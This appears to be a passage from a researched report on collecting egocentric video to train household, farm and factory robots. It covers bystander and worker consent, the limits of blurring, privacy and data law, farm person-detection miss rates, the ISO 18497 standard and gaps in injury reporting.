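Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife in Chennai, straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. According to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, she earns 250 rupees an hour. Her app sounds an alarm when it can't detect her hands. The alarm protects the quality of the footage, but it doesn't protect a relative who walks into the kitchen.

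Hundreds of people in Los Angeles do similar work. PetaPixel's *People Are Wearing Cameras While Cleaning to Teach AI* (2026) describes one who gets $80 for two hours of footage, well over ten times the hourly rate in Chennai. Zhou's *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (2026) reports that China's robotics industry is also mobilising large numbers of people to collect data.

The startup Memories.ai says its contributors recorded more than a million hours in the first month of a trial. The camera they wear clips to a mount on the head, chest or wrist and weighs under 45 grams, so a guest may not notice it. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) notes that such recordings can capture coworkers and passers-by.

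Even the person wearing the camera may know little about the terms. Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, paid vendors in a Bengaluru market to wear cameras while they served customers. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, found that the vendors had only a spoken agreement. Their pay started at 300 rupees an hour and fell to 200 for most of them within days, and the vendors said nobody had warned them. Instawork said that contributors review the rate before accepting work and can ask it to delete their data, but none of the workers Kava interviewed had heard of a deletion process.

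The vendors knew what the footage was for. One of them, a tailor, said the company had told her that a robot might one day do her job. She wasn't comfortable with this but needed the money. Clifton Rosario, a trade union leader, argues in Kava's article that her agreement doesn't make the arrangement legitimate, because people can't waive fundamental rights and because India's Supreme Court has recognised poverty as a form of force. Someone who rejects that argument could still think workers should have the terms in writing. The market's customers had even less say, since the camera filmed them as they paid.

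Some companies avoid bystanders by recording in places they control. Instawork advertised jobs paying 25,000 rupees a month for performing scripted tasks in an "Airbnb / Kitchen Setup". Objectways, which buys Sriramyachandra's videos, also has a studio with furnished mock apartments, where it changes the wallpaper after several thousand hours of filming. However, changing the wallpaper adds much less variety to the recordings than filming in a new home would.

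### Free repairs and a $30 cleaning

In October 2026 a data company called HUMXN offered homeowners in three cities free plumbing, electrical work, heating and air-conditioning repairs, and carpet cleaning in return for letting in a tradesperson wearing recording equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*. People who film their own chores can keep the drawer with their bank statements shut, but a plumber doesn't know which drawer that is and has to open the cupboard under the sink whatever is in it.

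Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup that offers robot house cleaning, is unusually open about recording its customers. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists record the whole visit, and customers can't turn them off. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes the company's website as saying that it trains its models on footage with unblurred faces and that "There is no separate, sanitized copy."

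Customers also grant Tau a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, and this licence continues after they close their accounts, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). Tau keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for it to be deleted.

Tau does offer some protection. It has disabled the microphones, promises not to run facial recognition, and keeps the robot out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in. Its labelling contractor can view the footage but not download it, which would have made the iRobot leak harder. An adult must stay at home during the visit, and anyone present, including a guest, can stop it, although this may cost the host $30.

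Some of the precautions also limit what the robot can learn about safety. Tau asks customers to shut pets away and doesn't let the robot pick up medicine, according to SecurityLab's *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире* (2026). These rules are sensible for a clumsy machine, but a policy trained on the visits will have few examples of pets and none of medicine being put away.

Tau's collection is still small, but SecurityLab reports that Tau wants to do 1,000 cleanings a week by 2027. If each takes an hour, that would produce about 52,000 hours of recordings a year, roughly 150 times as much as DROID contains.

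### Has NEO reached customers?

When 1X's humanoid robot, NEO, can't do a chore, a company employee can take control remotely with the owner's permission. The employee can then see and hear through the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

NEO had apparently not reached customers by early November 2026. In *NEO Factory* (2026), published in April, 1X said it had taken 10,000 orders in five days and that the robots then leaving the factory would go mainly to its own staff for testing, including at home. On 3 November, Koetsier still called the robot "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026), though 1X's chief executive had promised deliveries before the end of the year. The first bystanders are therefore likely to be the families and guests of 1X employees.

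Reports about the buyer's choices seem to conflict. Ynetnews' *NEO* says the first buyers must agree to let 1X staff see inside their homes through the robot's cameras. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X as saying that owners can always opt out of helping to improve NEO. Both may be true if the opt-out covers what 1X does with the recording afterwards but not the live view, which an operator needs for tasks such as folding a shirt.

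1X's published terms don't make clear who has agreed to be recorded. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 27 October, covers website visits, orders and job applications, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras, microphones or remote operators. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), customers accept the privacy policy when they pay their deposit and see the terms of sale only when they buy the robot. They can get the deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to buy, so they should have time to read the terms of sale and change their minds, but their guests won't see either document.

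### What dataset makers promise

Three datasets handle bystanders in different ways. *World In Your Hands*, a collection of people working with their hands, states that it contains none. This is the simplest promise and the easiest to check, since anyone with the footage could use a person-detection program to search for people other than the one wearing the camera. But a dataset without bystanders has the gap that HABIT was made to fill.

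In HABIT, both people at the table know they are being filmed and have an assigned task. Song and colleagues recorded no sound, blurred the faces in the released version and offer to remove a participant's recordings on request. As with DROID, though, they can't withdraw copies others have downloaded.

Reka, an AI company, collected its dataset by paying contractors to wear cameras and film in their own surroundings. It tells them to record only if the other adults present agree, and to keep people out of frame if they can't get that agreement. The instruction is reasonable, but it leaves contractors to judge what counts as agreement. A cleaner may find it hard to say no when an employer asks to record. The instruction also doesn't make clear what contractors should do about a child.

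Reka removed location data and device identifiers from the files and replaced each collector's identity with a scrambled code. Developers need the code to tell how many different homes the data cover, but it also links each collector's videos together. If a letter on the counter reveals an address in one video, anyone can use the code to find that collector's other videos.

### What blurring hides

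Blurring faces made almost no difference to how well the policy trained on HABIT worked, and no other protection has better evidence about its effect on performance. Tau could blur faces before its engineers or labelling contractors see the footage, and its policies would probably work about as well.

It is harder to blur faces reliably than the usual accuracy figures suggest. Suppose software finds 99% of faces in individual frames, and a guest faces the camera for ten seconds at 30 frames per second. On average, three of the 300 frames will show the guest's face clearly. If each miss were independent, the chance of hiding the face in every frame would be

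$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$$

In practice, misses tend to cluster, for example when someone turns their head, and software can fill gaps by tracking a face from one frame to the next. The true chance could therefore be much better than 5%. But a developer should report how many people appear unblurred at least once, since one clear frame is enough to recognise someone.

A person might also be recognised by their body, clothes, voice or home. For example, a neighbour might recognise the kitchen. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that people in images or videos may remain identifiable even after the best anonymisation.

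Blurring doesn't hide the person wearing the camera either. In a 2016 study, *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, Hoshen and Peleg identified people from the way their head-mounted cameras moved as they walked. With a few seconds of video, they were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. The method may work less well on chores such as slicing mangoes, because people move less than when they walk, but a dataset can contain hours of footage from one person, which could make identification easier.

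### Closed rooms, silent microphones and wrist cameras

Marking a room off limits controls where the robot goes, but not necessarily what it films. Tau gives its operators the customer's list of excluded areas, and The Robot Report says that NEO will have "no go" zones. Suppose a robot in a hallway stands 3 metres from an open bedroom door that is 80 centimetres wide, and the far wall is 4 metres beyond the door. The camera can see a strip of that wall

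$$0.8 \times \frac{3+4}{3} \approx 1.9 \text{ metres}$$

wide without the robot entering the room. The resident can prevent this by closing the door. Software could also black out excluded rooms in the video, but it would need an accurate map and would have to work while the robot turned.

Switching off the microphones keeps all conversation out of ordinary recordings. A policy that moves a vacuum cleaner probably loses little without sound, but Tau's operator can't hear a child scream behind the robot. The people at home therefore need another quick way to stop it, such as a large button. NEO's operator can hear a scream, but can also hear private conversations, including arguments.

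Recording only with wrist cameras keeps most faces out of the footage. These cameras can still capture medicine labels at close range, and Shao reports that developers want wrist footage anyway because it shows exactly when a hand touches an object. The main drawback is reduced safety, because a policy that receives only the view in front of its gripper may not detect someone leaning in from the side. Footage with faces blurred but bodies visible would therefore suit a robot that works near people better than wrist footage alone.

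The strongest protection is to keep the recordings on the robot. Matic Robots' *Privacy Policy* says that the company's cleaning robot processes everything locally, and that it collects no video or audio unless a customer authorises it for support. This removes most of the ways a stranger could see the footage, but the company gets no training videos from ordinary cleaning and has to find them elsewhere.

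A robot can have a powerful onboard computer and still send data elsewhere. 1X says that each NEO carries a chip that can run its AI without relying heavily on remote computers, but the company still collects data from the robot's work, and a remote operator needs live video. As a compromise, the robot could blur faces and cut unneeded footage before sending anything. Some apps for egocentric video already let contributors trim private moments before uploading a clip, but this protects a visitor only if the contributor notices the visitor and cares enough to cut them out.

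### Visitors, nannies and cleaners

Most research on privacy in smart homes has focused on the people who buy the devices. More recent studies also look at visitors, residents who didn't choose the device, and children whose parents installed it. Unlike the owner, these people can't change the settings and may not know that the device records.

In an informal poll, TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from "your in-home data". Of the 870 people who answered, 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy, nearly half were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, and only 48 were happy with it. The poll asked about data from people's own homes, so it doesn't show how they would feel about a robot in a friend's home.

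Domestic workers have the least freedom to object. Unlike a dinner guest, a nanny who leaves early to avoid the robot could lose a week's pay or the job. Domestic workers also spend far longer in front of the cameras than guests do. The Gadgeteer reports that X Square Robot has been sending robots into homes in China alongside human cleaners for about $7 a visit. The cleaner is probably in view of the robot as it learns to do the same work.

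IAPP recommends that anyone who shares a space with a robot be able to make informed decisions about their own privacy. In a home, this could mean a light that shows when the robot is recording, a notice the host gives visitors before they arrive, and a pause button anyone can press. The company can build the light and the button, but a nanny would also need a promise, which only her employer can make, that pressing the button won't count against her.

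### Where the law applies

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to individuals who handle personal data for a "purely personal or household activity". A parent who saves a robot's video of a toddler's first steps is therefore exempt. But in 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same exemption in an earlier law didn't cover František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite.

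Someone in the EU who films their kitchen for a data company probably can't rely on the exemption either, since they are selling the footage, and the company certainly can't. The company needs a legal ground for using the data of each person it can identify, including the babysitter, and the buyer can't consent for her.

The company doesn't always need the babysitter's consent, because the GDPR also lets it rely on its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the interests of the people recorded. It then has to tell those people about the recording and consider their objections. This is difficult if the company doesn't know about the babysitter, so in practice it would have to depend on the family to pass the message on.

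Under the GDPR, video of a face becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can identify the person. Using it for identification requires stricter grounds, such as explicit consent. Health information gets similar protection, so video that clearly shows someone's prescription could cause a company more legal trouble than video of their face.

The GDPR gives little protection to people in San Francisco or Bengaluru unless the company recording them is based in the EU. In April 2025, TechRadar counted only 20 US states with data privacy laws. California's law is one of the strongest, but it mainly covers businesses that have revenue above about $26 million a year, that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 people or households, or that make at least half of their revenue from selling or sharing such data. Tau is probably too small to meet any of these conditions.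 If so, its customers depend mostly on the promises in its terms.

California also prohibits recording or electronically eavesdropping on a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Tau avoids this problem by disabling the microphones. An operator who listens through NEO might break this law if a guest believes the conversation is private.

Illinois has a stricter law for biometric data, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally or recklessly. TechRadar reports that Sony could not sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois because the dog used facial recognition to remember family members.

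A robot that recognises its owners may also have to scan visitors' faces to tell that they aren't the owners, but the visitors may have no legal claim. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who had never used Facebook sued because the company had analysed his face in photographs his friends had uploaded. A federal appeals court ruled against him because the resulting "face signatures" could not identify him. A robot might fall outside the law for the same reason if it compares a guest's face with the family's and immediately discards the result, but probably not if it stores data to recognise the guest on later visits.

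The Illinois law excludes photographs, and a training video without facial recognition would probably fall outside it too. Tau's unblurred footage therefore seems to carry less legal risk under this law than a robot dog that greets people by name, even though the footage reveals much more about the home.

### What can someone withdraw after training?

A person who withdraws may want the company to stop using the recording, delete it, or remove what a model has learned from it. The company can easily do the first two if it has kept track of its files. Tau promises to delete footage on request and not to use it again, but says it can't "un-train" a model. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer interviewed by TechRadar, calls it "virtually impossible to completely unwind" a model trained on someone's sensitive data.

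Companies can sometimes keep recordings that customers think they have deleted. Schneier's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* cites an Australian report that Ecovacs's privacy terms allowed it to keep and use photos, videos and voice recordings after customers had deleted them in the app. Tau separately keeps a record of each cleaning for seven years, including anything that went wrong. Such records are useful if someone later reports an injury, so a company should probably keep them even when it deletes the video.

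Developers can completely remove a recording's influence by training a new model from scratch without it. This would be far too expensive for a single request, but a company could collect requests and leave out all of those recordings the next time it trains from scratch. If each new version instead starts from the parameters of the last one, some of the deleted recording's influence may remain however many updates follow.

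Regulators can require companies to delete models trained on recordings, as well as the recordings themselves. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of giving employees and contractors access to customers' private videos and using videos to train algorithms without consent. Under the settlement, Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. In the EU, the European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that authorities could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. These measures apply to unlawful use, so someone who validly agreed and later changed their mind has a weaker case. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier use unlawful.

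For most people, deleting the video matters more than changing the model trained on it. Anyone who gets hold of the video can see their home, while one hour of footage among 52,000 will have little effect on a policy that outputs only movements. Changing the model becomes more important if it is a policy fine-tuned in a single home, which can reveal the household's habits, or a video model, which might reproduce the room.

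Deletion is also harder for bystanders to request, because the company has to find them in its recordings. Tau doesn't match faces across visits, which protects guests from being tracked but also prevents it from searching for a particular guest. A guest would have to know which company's robot was in the home, and give the address and the time of the visit. A shopper who passed a vendor wearing a camera on his head in a Bengaluru market is unlikely to know any of this except roughly when they were there.

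## What is different on farms and in other workplaces?

A farm is often both a home and a workplace. Children may live beside the field, hired pickers come and go with the season, and the robot working among them may weigh two tons. Developers also have far fewer recordings of robots handling crops than of robots handling household objects such as cups.

### Peppers, strawberries and artificial trees

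Kim, Silwal and Kantor (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Pepper Harvesting*, published demonstrations from an open field. Over two days at an Iowa State University research station, they recorded 300 pickings with handheld shears that cut a pepper's stem and keep hold of it. The usual way of tracking a handheld gripper works badly outdoors, because wind moves the leaves and every picked pepper changes the scene, so the team used a camera on a tripod to follow a patterned cube on top of the tool. After a person parked a robot arm with matching shears by the plant and pointed its camera at the fruit, the arm succeeded in about 29% of its attempts.

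Several groups work on strawberries. *HarvestFlex* (2026) fine-tuned VLAs for a greenhouse on 227 teleoperated episodes totalling 3.7 hours, about 1% of DROID's length. *Pedicel-Targeted Strawberry Harvesting via Imitation Learning on a Low-Cost Teleoperated Robotic Arm* (2026) released 130 demonstrations of grasping the stem, which is at most 3 millimetres thick. *Learning to Pick* (2025) built a teleoperation system for fruit that grows in clusters. *Strawberry Robotic Operation Interface* (2025) collected data in a field that a village grower provided.

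Other farm datasets contain no real robot touching a plant. *Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained software to find the fruit using 653 of its own photographs and 3,100 public ones, and trained the arm to move in simulation. *Learning to Prune Branches in Modern Tree-Fruit Orchards* (2025) used computer-generated trees. The 50 demonstrations in *Enhanced View Planning for Robotic Harvesting* (2025) show a person moving a simulated camera around a pepper. *AgriVLN* (2025) covers only navigation, with a robot dog that can go forward, turn or stop.

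Weeding rovers mainly need to steer along rows and avoid obstacles. Commercial milking robots have generally used lasers or cameras to find the teats and then followed programmed movements, so they have had less need for demonstrations.

In Kim and colleagues' protocol, a single picker approaches a pepper, cuts it and draws back. If someone reached for the same pepper as the robot, their fingers would be where the recordings show only stems and leaves. We can only infer how the policy would respond, but the robot cuts with shears, so a mistake could injure them.

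### People behind leaves

A kitchen robot that brushes against something soft has probably made a mistake, but an orchard robot may have to push through branches, and a picker may be standing behind them. A laser scanner can't reliably distinguish a person from tall weeds that the machine is supposed to drive over.

Some farm robots can hurt people without touching them. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) analyses the hazards of a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light. The riskiest case it identifies is a person approaching unnoticed from the side while the robot moves from one row to the next. *Food's future*, a review of farm robotics, also warns that animals may panic at a robot's noise or vibration and injure themselves or nearby workers.

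When crews change often, it is harder to rely on people knowing the robot. HABIT's partners knew what to expect from it, but a farm that hires new pickers every week will have people each week who have never worked with it. The farmer can brief each new crew, but a briefing won't do much to protect a four-year-old who lives on the farm.

### How often do detectors miss someone?

The most detailed test dates back to 2017. For *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues filmed 11 people from a tractor in a Florida orange grove and from a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard. They labelled 76,662 images in which people stood, crouched, climbed ladders or stepped in front of the vehicle, and they used mannequins instead of people for falls.

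The team trained four detectors on these images. On new images from the same orchards, the best one missed 41% of people on average.

| What the image shows | Share missed by the best detector |
|---|---|
| More than 70% of the person visible | 33% |
| 30% to 70% visible | 53% |
| Less than 30% visible | 83% |
| Person falling, lying down or on a ladder | 59% |

These rates are averages over several settings, and some of the people counted as "misses" were detected but located inaccurately. Newer detectors would probably do better.

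A moving tractor also gets more than one look. At about 2.2 metres per second and 7.5 images per second, the camera took ten images in every 3 metres. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing the same person in all ten would be

$$0.53^{10} \approx 0.2\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.83^{10} \approx 16\%$$

for someone partly hidden or almost completely hidden. The real chances are probably higher, because the branch that hides a person in one image usually still hides them in the next.

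Training a detector on recordings from the kind of place where it would be used made a large difference. A detector trained only on the orange grove found 43% of people in the apple orchard, while one trained on both found 66%. Adding pictures of city pedestrians made the overall result slightly worse. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports a similar problem with a detector trained on street scenes. When tested on 100 images of people in kiwifruit orchards, the detector missed some people and drew inaccurate boxes around others.

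The way a farmer mounts a sensor can also create a blind spot. *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-ton weeding rover called Grillon, whose laser scanner sits 80 centimetres above the ground so that the crop doesn't keep stopping the rover. The scanner can't detect anything below that height, which would include most one-year-olds and any adult lying down.

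Biardeau and colleagues added a camera to a rover and trained its software on 5,400 images of rapeseed fields without obstacles, so that it flags anything that looks different. It scored 0.973 at recognising images with obstacles in rapeseed but 0.880 in corn, where small shadows could trigger false alarms. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the test obstacles were objects such as hoses, fence posts and plastic, and the scores don't separate people from debris. A faster version of the software can stop the rover within 57 centimetres at full speed, so detecting an obstacle seems harder than stopping for it.

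Empty recordings help this kind of detector because a person stands out against them, whereas a picking policy trained on the same empty field would learn nothing about people. But retraining the detector on harvest footage, with pickers in every row, might teach it to treat pickers as part of the normal scene.

Weather is the other main problem. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, set up an outdoor stand on a farm site that moved a child-sized dummy past 15 sensor systems, day and night. They analysed one laser scanner in detail and found that fog affected it most. When visibility fell below 200 metres, the scanner reported objects where the dummy wasn't. A farmer whose machine keeps stopping in fog may want to make the scanner less sensitive, which could also make it miss people.

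These datasets therefore include some farm hazards, but they are mostly meant for detecting people, not for teaching a robot arm how to behave near them. The orchard images contain people behind leaves, strong sunlight and deep shadow. A dummy represents children. Biardeau and colleagues count animals as obstacles but don't mention any in their test images. The eleven people filmed in the orchards can't represent the clothes, builds and working habits of a season's pickers.

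### What ISO 18497 requires

ISO 18497 is the international safety standard for farm machines that work partly or fully by themselves. Its second part, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), covers systems that protect people and obstacles. Manufacturers have to prevent these systems from missing a person, detecting them late, mistaking them for something else or getting their position wrong. They also have to restrict users' ability to adjust the systems beyond their stated limits.

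The standard lists causes of failure that manufacturers should expect, including crops, dust, direct sunlight and rough ground that tilts the sensor. The list also includes training that leaves a model unable to interpret real conditions, so poor training data is explicitly a safety matter. But the requirement to prevent missed detections doesn't set a maximum miss rate. ISO describes the document as a set of design principles, which standards for particular machines can make more specific. It doesn't apply to forestry, public roads or machines built before it came out in July 2024.

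Testers have started to turn the principles into trials. In France, agrifoodTEF's *ARPA 4* places mannequins in artificial crop rows and checks that the robot stops, though a mannequin there is easier to detect than a picker bending under a real tree. ARRNet's *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), from a British network on farm robot regulation, tells testers to record each missed detection along with the distance, angle, lighting and anything in the way. If manufacturers published those records, buyers could compare how often different machines miss a half-hidden person.

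### Who owns what a robot records on a farm?

The law rarely treats recordings as property, so although farmers often speak of owning their data, their rights over it usually depend on the contract that came with the machine. In the United States, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several companies agreed in 2014 on voluntary principles, which state that farmers own the information generated on their farms.

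The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives farmers firmer rights over data but doesn't settle who owns it. The user of a connected machine can obtain the data it generates and have it sent to another company, but the data can't be used to build a competing machine. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user to use non-personal data. The Act generally doesn't cover what a company derives from the data through substantial further work, which probably includes a trained policy. So a grower might get the video of a harvest, while the developer keeps the picking skill the robot learned from it.

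In Europe, a farmer can't consent for the pickers who appear in the video, just as a robot's buyer can't consent for a babysitter. A picker who stayed for three weeks may be working in another country by the time the developer trains a policy.

### Head cameras in factories

Factories supply much more footage. *RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,000 hours of manual work from 11 countries. Workers recorded it during paid shifts with a 250-gram hat that carries six cameras. Build AI, the company behind Egocentric-100K, had already released Egocentric-10K, which contains another 10,000 hours from factories. Researchers already use this footage to train robots. *Zeva-Ego* (2026) selected 4,439 hours of it for a model that handles objects.

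DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear cameras to record training data for robots. A video of some of them went viral in April, and Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* traced it to a clothing factory in Gurugram owned by Pearl Global Industries. The cameras came from Egolab.AI, a startup that Build AI had bought in March.

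According to Egolab's documents, workers volunteer. Workers at the factory told Scroll that nobody had obtained their consent, verbally or in writing. Egolab's head of business operations replied that the company had obtained it "in our own way" and did not elaborate.

openDemocracy interviewed 20 workers at this company and at a separate firm, Pearl Apparel, and The Wire's *Told to Train AI Models Indian Workers Fought Back* republished their accounts. Human resources staff at Pearl Apparel said the cameras would show clients the quality of the work and so lead to pay rises. Some tailors didn't believe it. They opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found that the devices had recorded everything they said. A human resources manager there said that senior management hadn't explained the purpose to them either.

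NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a woman packing aprons in a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. When a reporter met her in October, she said it was the third time she had been told to wear a camera. She learned from the reporter that the footage was meant to train robots.

Payment went mostly to the employers. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, says factories were paid for taking part. The workers at the two factories near Delhi received a carton of mango drink.

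Reporters from different outlets heard similar complaints at different factories, so poor explanations are unlikely to be one manager's oversight. But these accounts cover only a few sites, and we can't estimate from them what share of the hours in the big public datasets came from people who didn't know what they were recording for.

### Could they refuse?

Recording can be harder to refuse at work than at home, where someone who changes their mind about a $30 robot cleaning can cancel it. A tailor who doesn't want to wear a camera has to say no to a supervisor, who may also influence their overtime or whether they keep the job.

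Few of the workers openDemocracy interviewed describe refusing openly. Instead, workers took the cameras off, or kept putting them on and removing them to make the footage useless. One woman said the camera hurt her head and her supervisor repeatedly told her to put it back on. A manager at Pearl Apparel said that no worker wore the camera for the full eight hours, and that senior management called to ask why. Both factories dropped the trial after two weeks. The workers' resistance may have been the reason, although strikes over pay were also disrupting the area at the time.

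European data protection authorities have long been sceptical of consent at work. In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board says employees are unlikely to be able to consent freely because they may fear the consequences of refusing. An employer would normally need another legal ground, and it would be hard to argue that making shirts requires selling film of the workers to a robotics company.

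In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a supermarket's decision to secretly film its tills for ten days because the supermarket reasonably suspected serious theft. A company collecting thousands of hours of footage to train robots has no comparable reason to film workers secretly.

The Wire reports that most of the privacy provisions in India's 2023 data protection law, including those on consent, don't take effect until mid-2027. Even then, the law will let employers process some data without consent "for the purposes of employment". It will be up to the courts to decide whether that includes selling footage to train another company's robots.

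Individual consent also doesn't protect workers from the effects of each other's choices, and no privacy law fills this gap. If one tailor refuses to be recorded and another agrees, the robot can still learn the seam, and both tailors may lose work to it. Astha Kapoor, who co-founded the Bengaluru research firm Aapti Institute, argues in Scroll that workers therefore need collective rights over such data. Germany already gives employees a similar right over monitoring. Where a company has a works council, an elected body that represents employees, management needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, almost certainly including head cameras.

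In July, eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* (2026) said that recording workers to train robots had not yet emerged as a practice in Singapore, but that manufacturers there would face the same issues of consent, surveillance and ownership as those in India.

### Why a recording of skill also measures the worker

To teach a robot to sew a seam, a developer wants to know where a tailor's hands were, when each step began and ended, and whether the seam came out straight. The same information shows how fast the tailor works, how often they stop and how many seams they spoil.

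Egolab offered factories this second use in return for the recordings. Its sample report, which Scroll saw, identified a "best worker" and a "worst worker" by the time each spent working. It estimated that workers spent an average of 2.2 hours a day not working, at a cost to the factory of about 33,000 rupees a day. It also noted that colleagues had gathered near the wearer of one camera between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m.

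Blurring faces does little to hide a worker from the employer. At Pearl Global, the camera team wrote each device's serial number next to the worker's staff ID. Public datasets can keep part of this link between footage and worker. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Egocentric 10K* describes a sample from a single factory, "Factory 51", with a limited number of videos per worker. Researchers need videos grouped by worker to avoid training on too much footage of one person, but a manager who recognised the factory and had an old shift list might be able to identify the workers.

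Measuring people this way could also make the recordings less safe to learn from. A tailor ranked by idle time has a reason to reach under the needle before it stops, and a cook has a reason to squeeze past a colleague carrying hot oil instead of waiting. Behaviour cloning would train a robot to copy both shortcuts, and a filter for idle frames might delete footage of more careful workers waiting. No study described here has tested whether ranking workers changes what they demonstrate. A developer could find out by recording the same tasks with and without productivity reports and comparing how often people take shortcuts.

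## What do incident reports show about physical harm?

None of the main injury reporting systems appears to track which recordings a robot's policy learned from, and most don't track whether the robot had a learned policy at all. If a sewing robot copied a rushed tailor's habit of reaching under the needle before it stops, and its arm crushed a worker's finger, the employer would probably report an ordinary machine accident.

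### Who would record an injury?

In the United States, employers must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within 8 hours, and a work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. They give the time, the place and the names of the people involved, and briefly describe what happened. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in such reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the injuries were mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly resulted in broken legs and feet.

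OSHA's rules protect employees, so the reports leave out many of the people who will be around a home robot. OSHA doesn't apply the rules to families who hire a nanny or cleaner for ordinary housework, and Congress has long barred it from spending money to enforce them on most farms with ten or fewer employees. If a NEO robot being tested in a 1X employee's home hurt the employee's child, 1X would not have to tell OSHA, because the child doesn't work for 1X.

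Workers' compensation claims include much less serious injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, or about 54 a year in one state. The OSHA reports contain only about 10 robot accidents a year for the whole country. Most of the Ohio injuries were minor, and 85% led to no more than a week off work. About a fifth were strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting robot parts, so a "robot-related" claim doesn't always mean a robot hit someone.

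Suresh and colleagues found these claims by searching the state's records for words such as "robot" and "cobot", then having three people read each of the 2,399 matching descriptions. Each description is one to three sentences long. In 55% of the robot claims, reviewers couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they couldn't tell whether it had power. Descriptions this short are unlikely to identify the software the robot was running.

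The number of claims fell by about half over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped. This is encouraging for factories, but the data end in 2020, before companies began deploying VLAs. Only five claims came from agriculture, forestry and fishing.

A standard code for robot injuries would make them easier to find, but the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health noted in 2019 that none existed (Claims Journal, 2019). Investigators in Washington State rely on keyword searches, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*.

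The Consumer Product Safety Commission is the main US source of data on injuries at home. It estimates injuries from a sample of roughly 100 hospital emergency departments, using a product code and a short description of each accident. Manufacturers must also report to the commission within 24 hours if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A broken robot joint would clearly be a defect, but it is less clear whether a policy that regularly moves the robot too close to people would count, especially if the company had already replaced that policy in a weekly update.

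In the EU, manufacturers have had to report deaths and serious injuries from consumer products since December 2024. They must identify the product and describe the circumstances if they know them, but they don't have to report which version of its control policy the robot was running.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI, using software to write the summaries and labels. Its entry on the NEO robot, *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes*, is classed as a hazard because nobody had been harmed. Counting the monitor's entries is a poor way to count injuries because some describe only what might happen.

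The Machine Record is a newer public register of incidents involving commercial robots. A single document from a regulator or court is enough for an entry, but a case based on news needs reports from two independent outlets. Companies can publish replies on the register. One entry, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, takes its facts from OSHA. It gives the date, severity and type of source, but lists the location as "not established" and has no field for the software or for who was controlling the robot.

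A lawsuit may be the only way for an injured person to force a company to hand over its logs and training recordings. But many cases settle before trial, often on confidential terms. Companies can publish their own figures, but Weave's and Ultra's don't include how many takeovers prevented an injury.

### What was moving the robot?

Flawed training data can directly cause an accident only if a learned policy is controlling the robot. A remote operator might instead have been steering, the robot might have been following a fixed program, or a part might have failed. The best-documented accidents mostly involve fixed programs.

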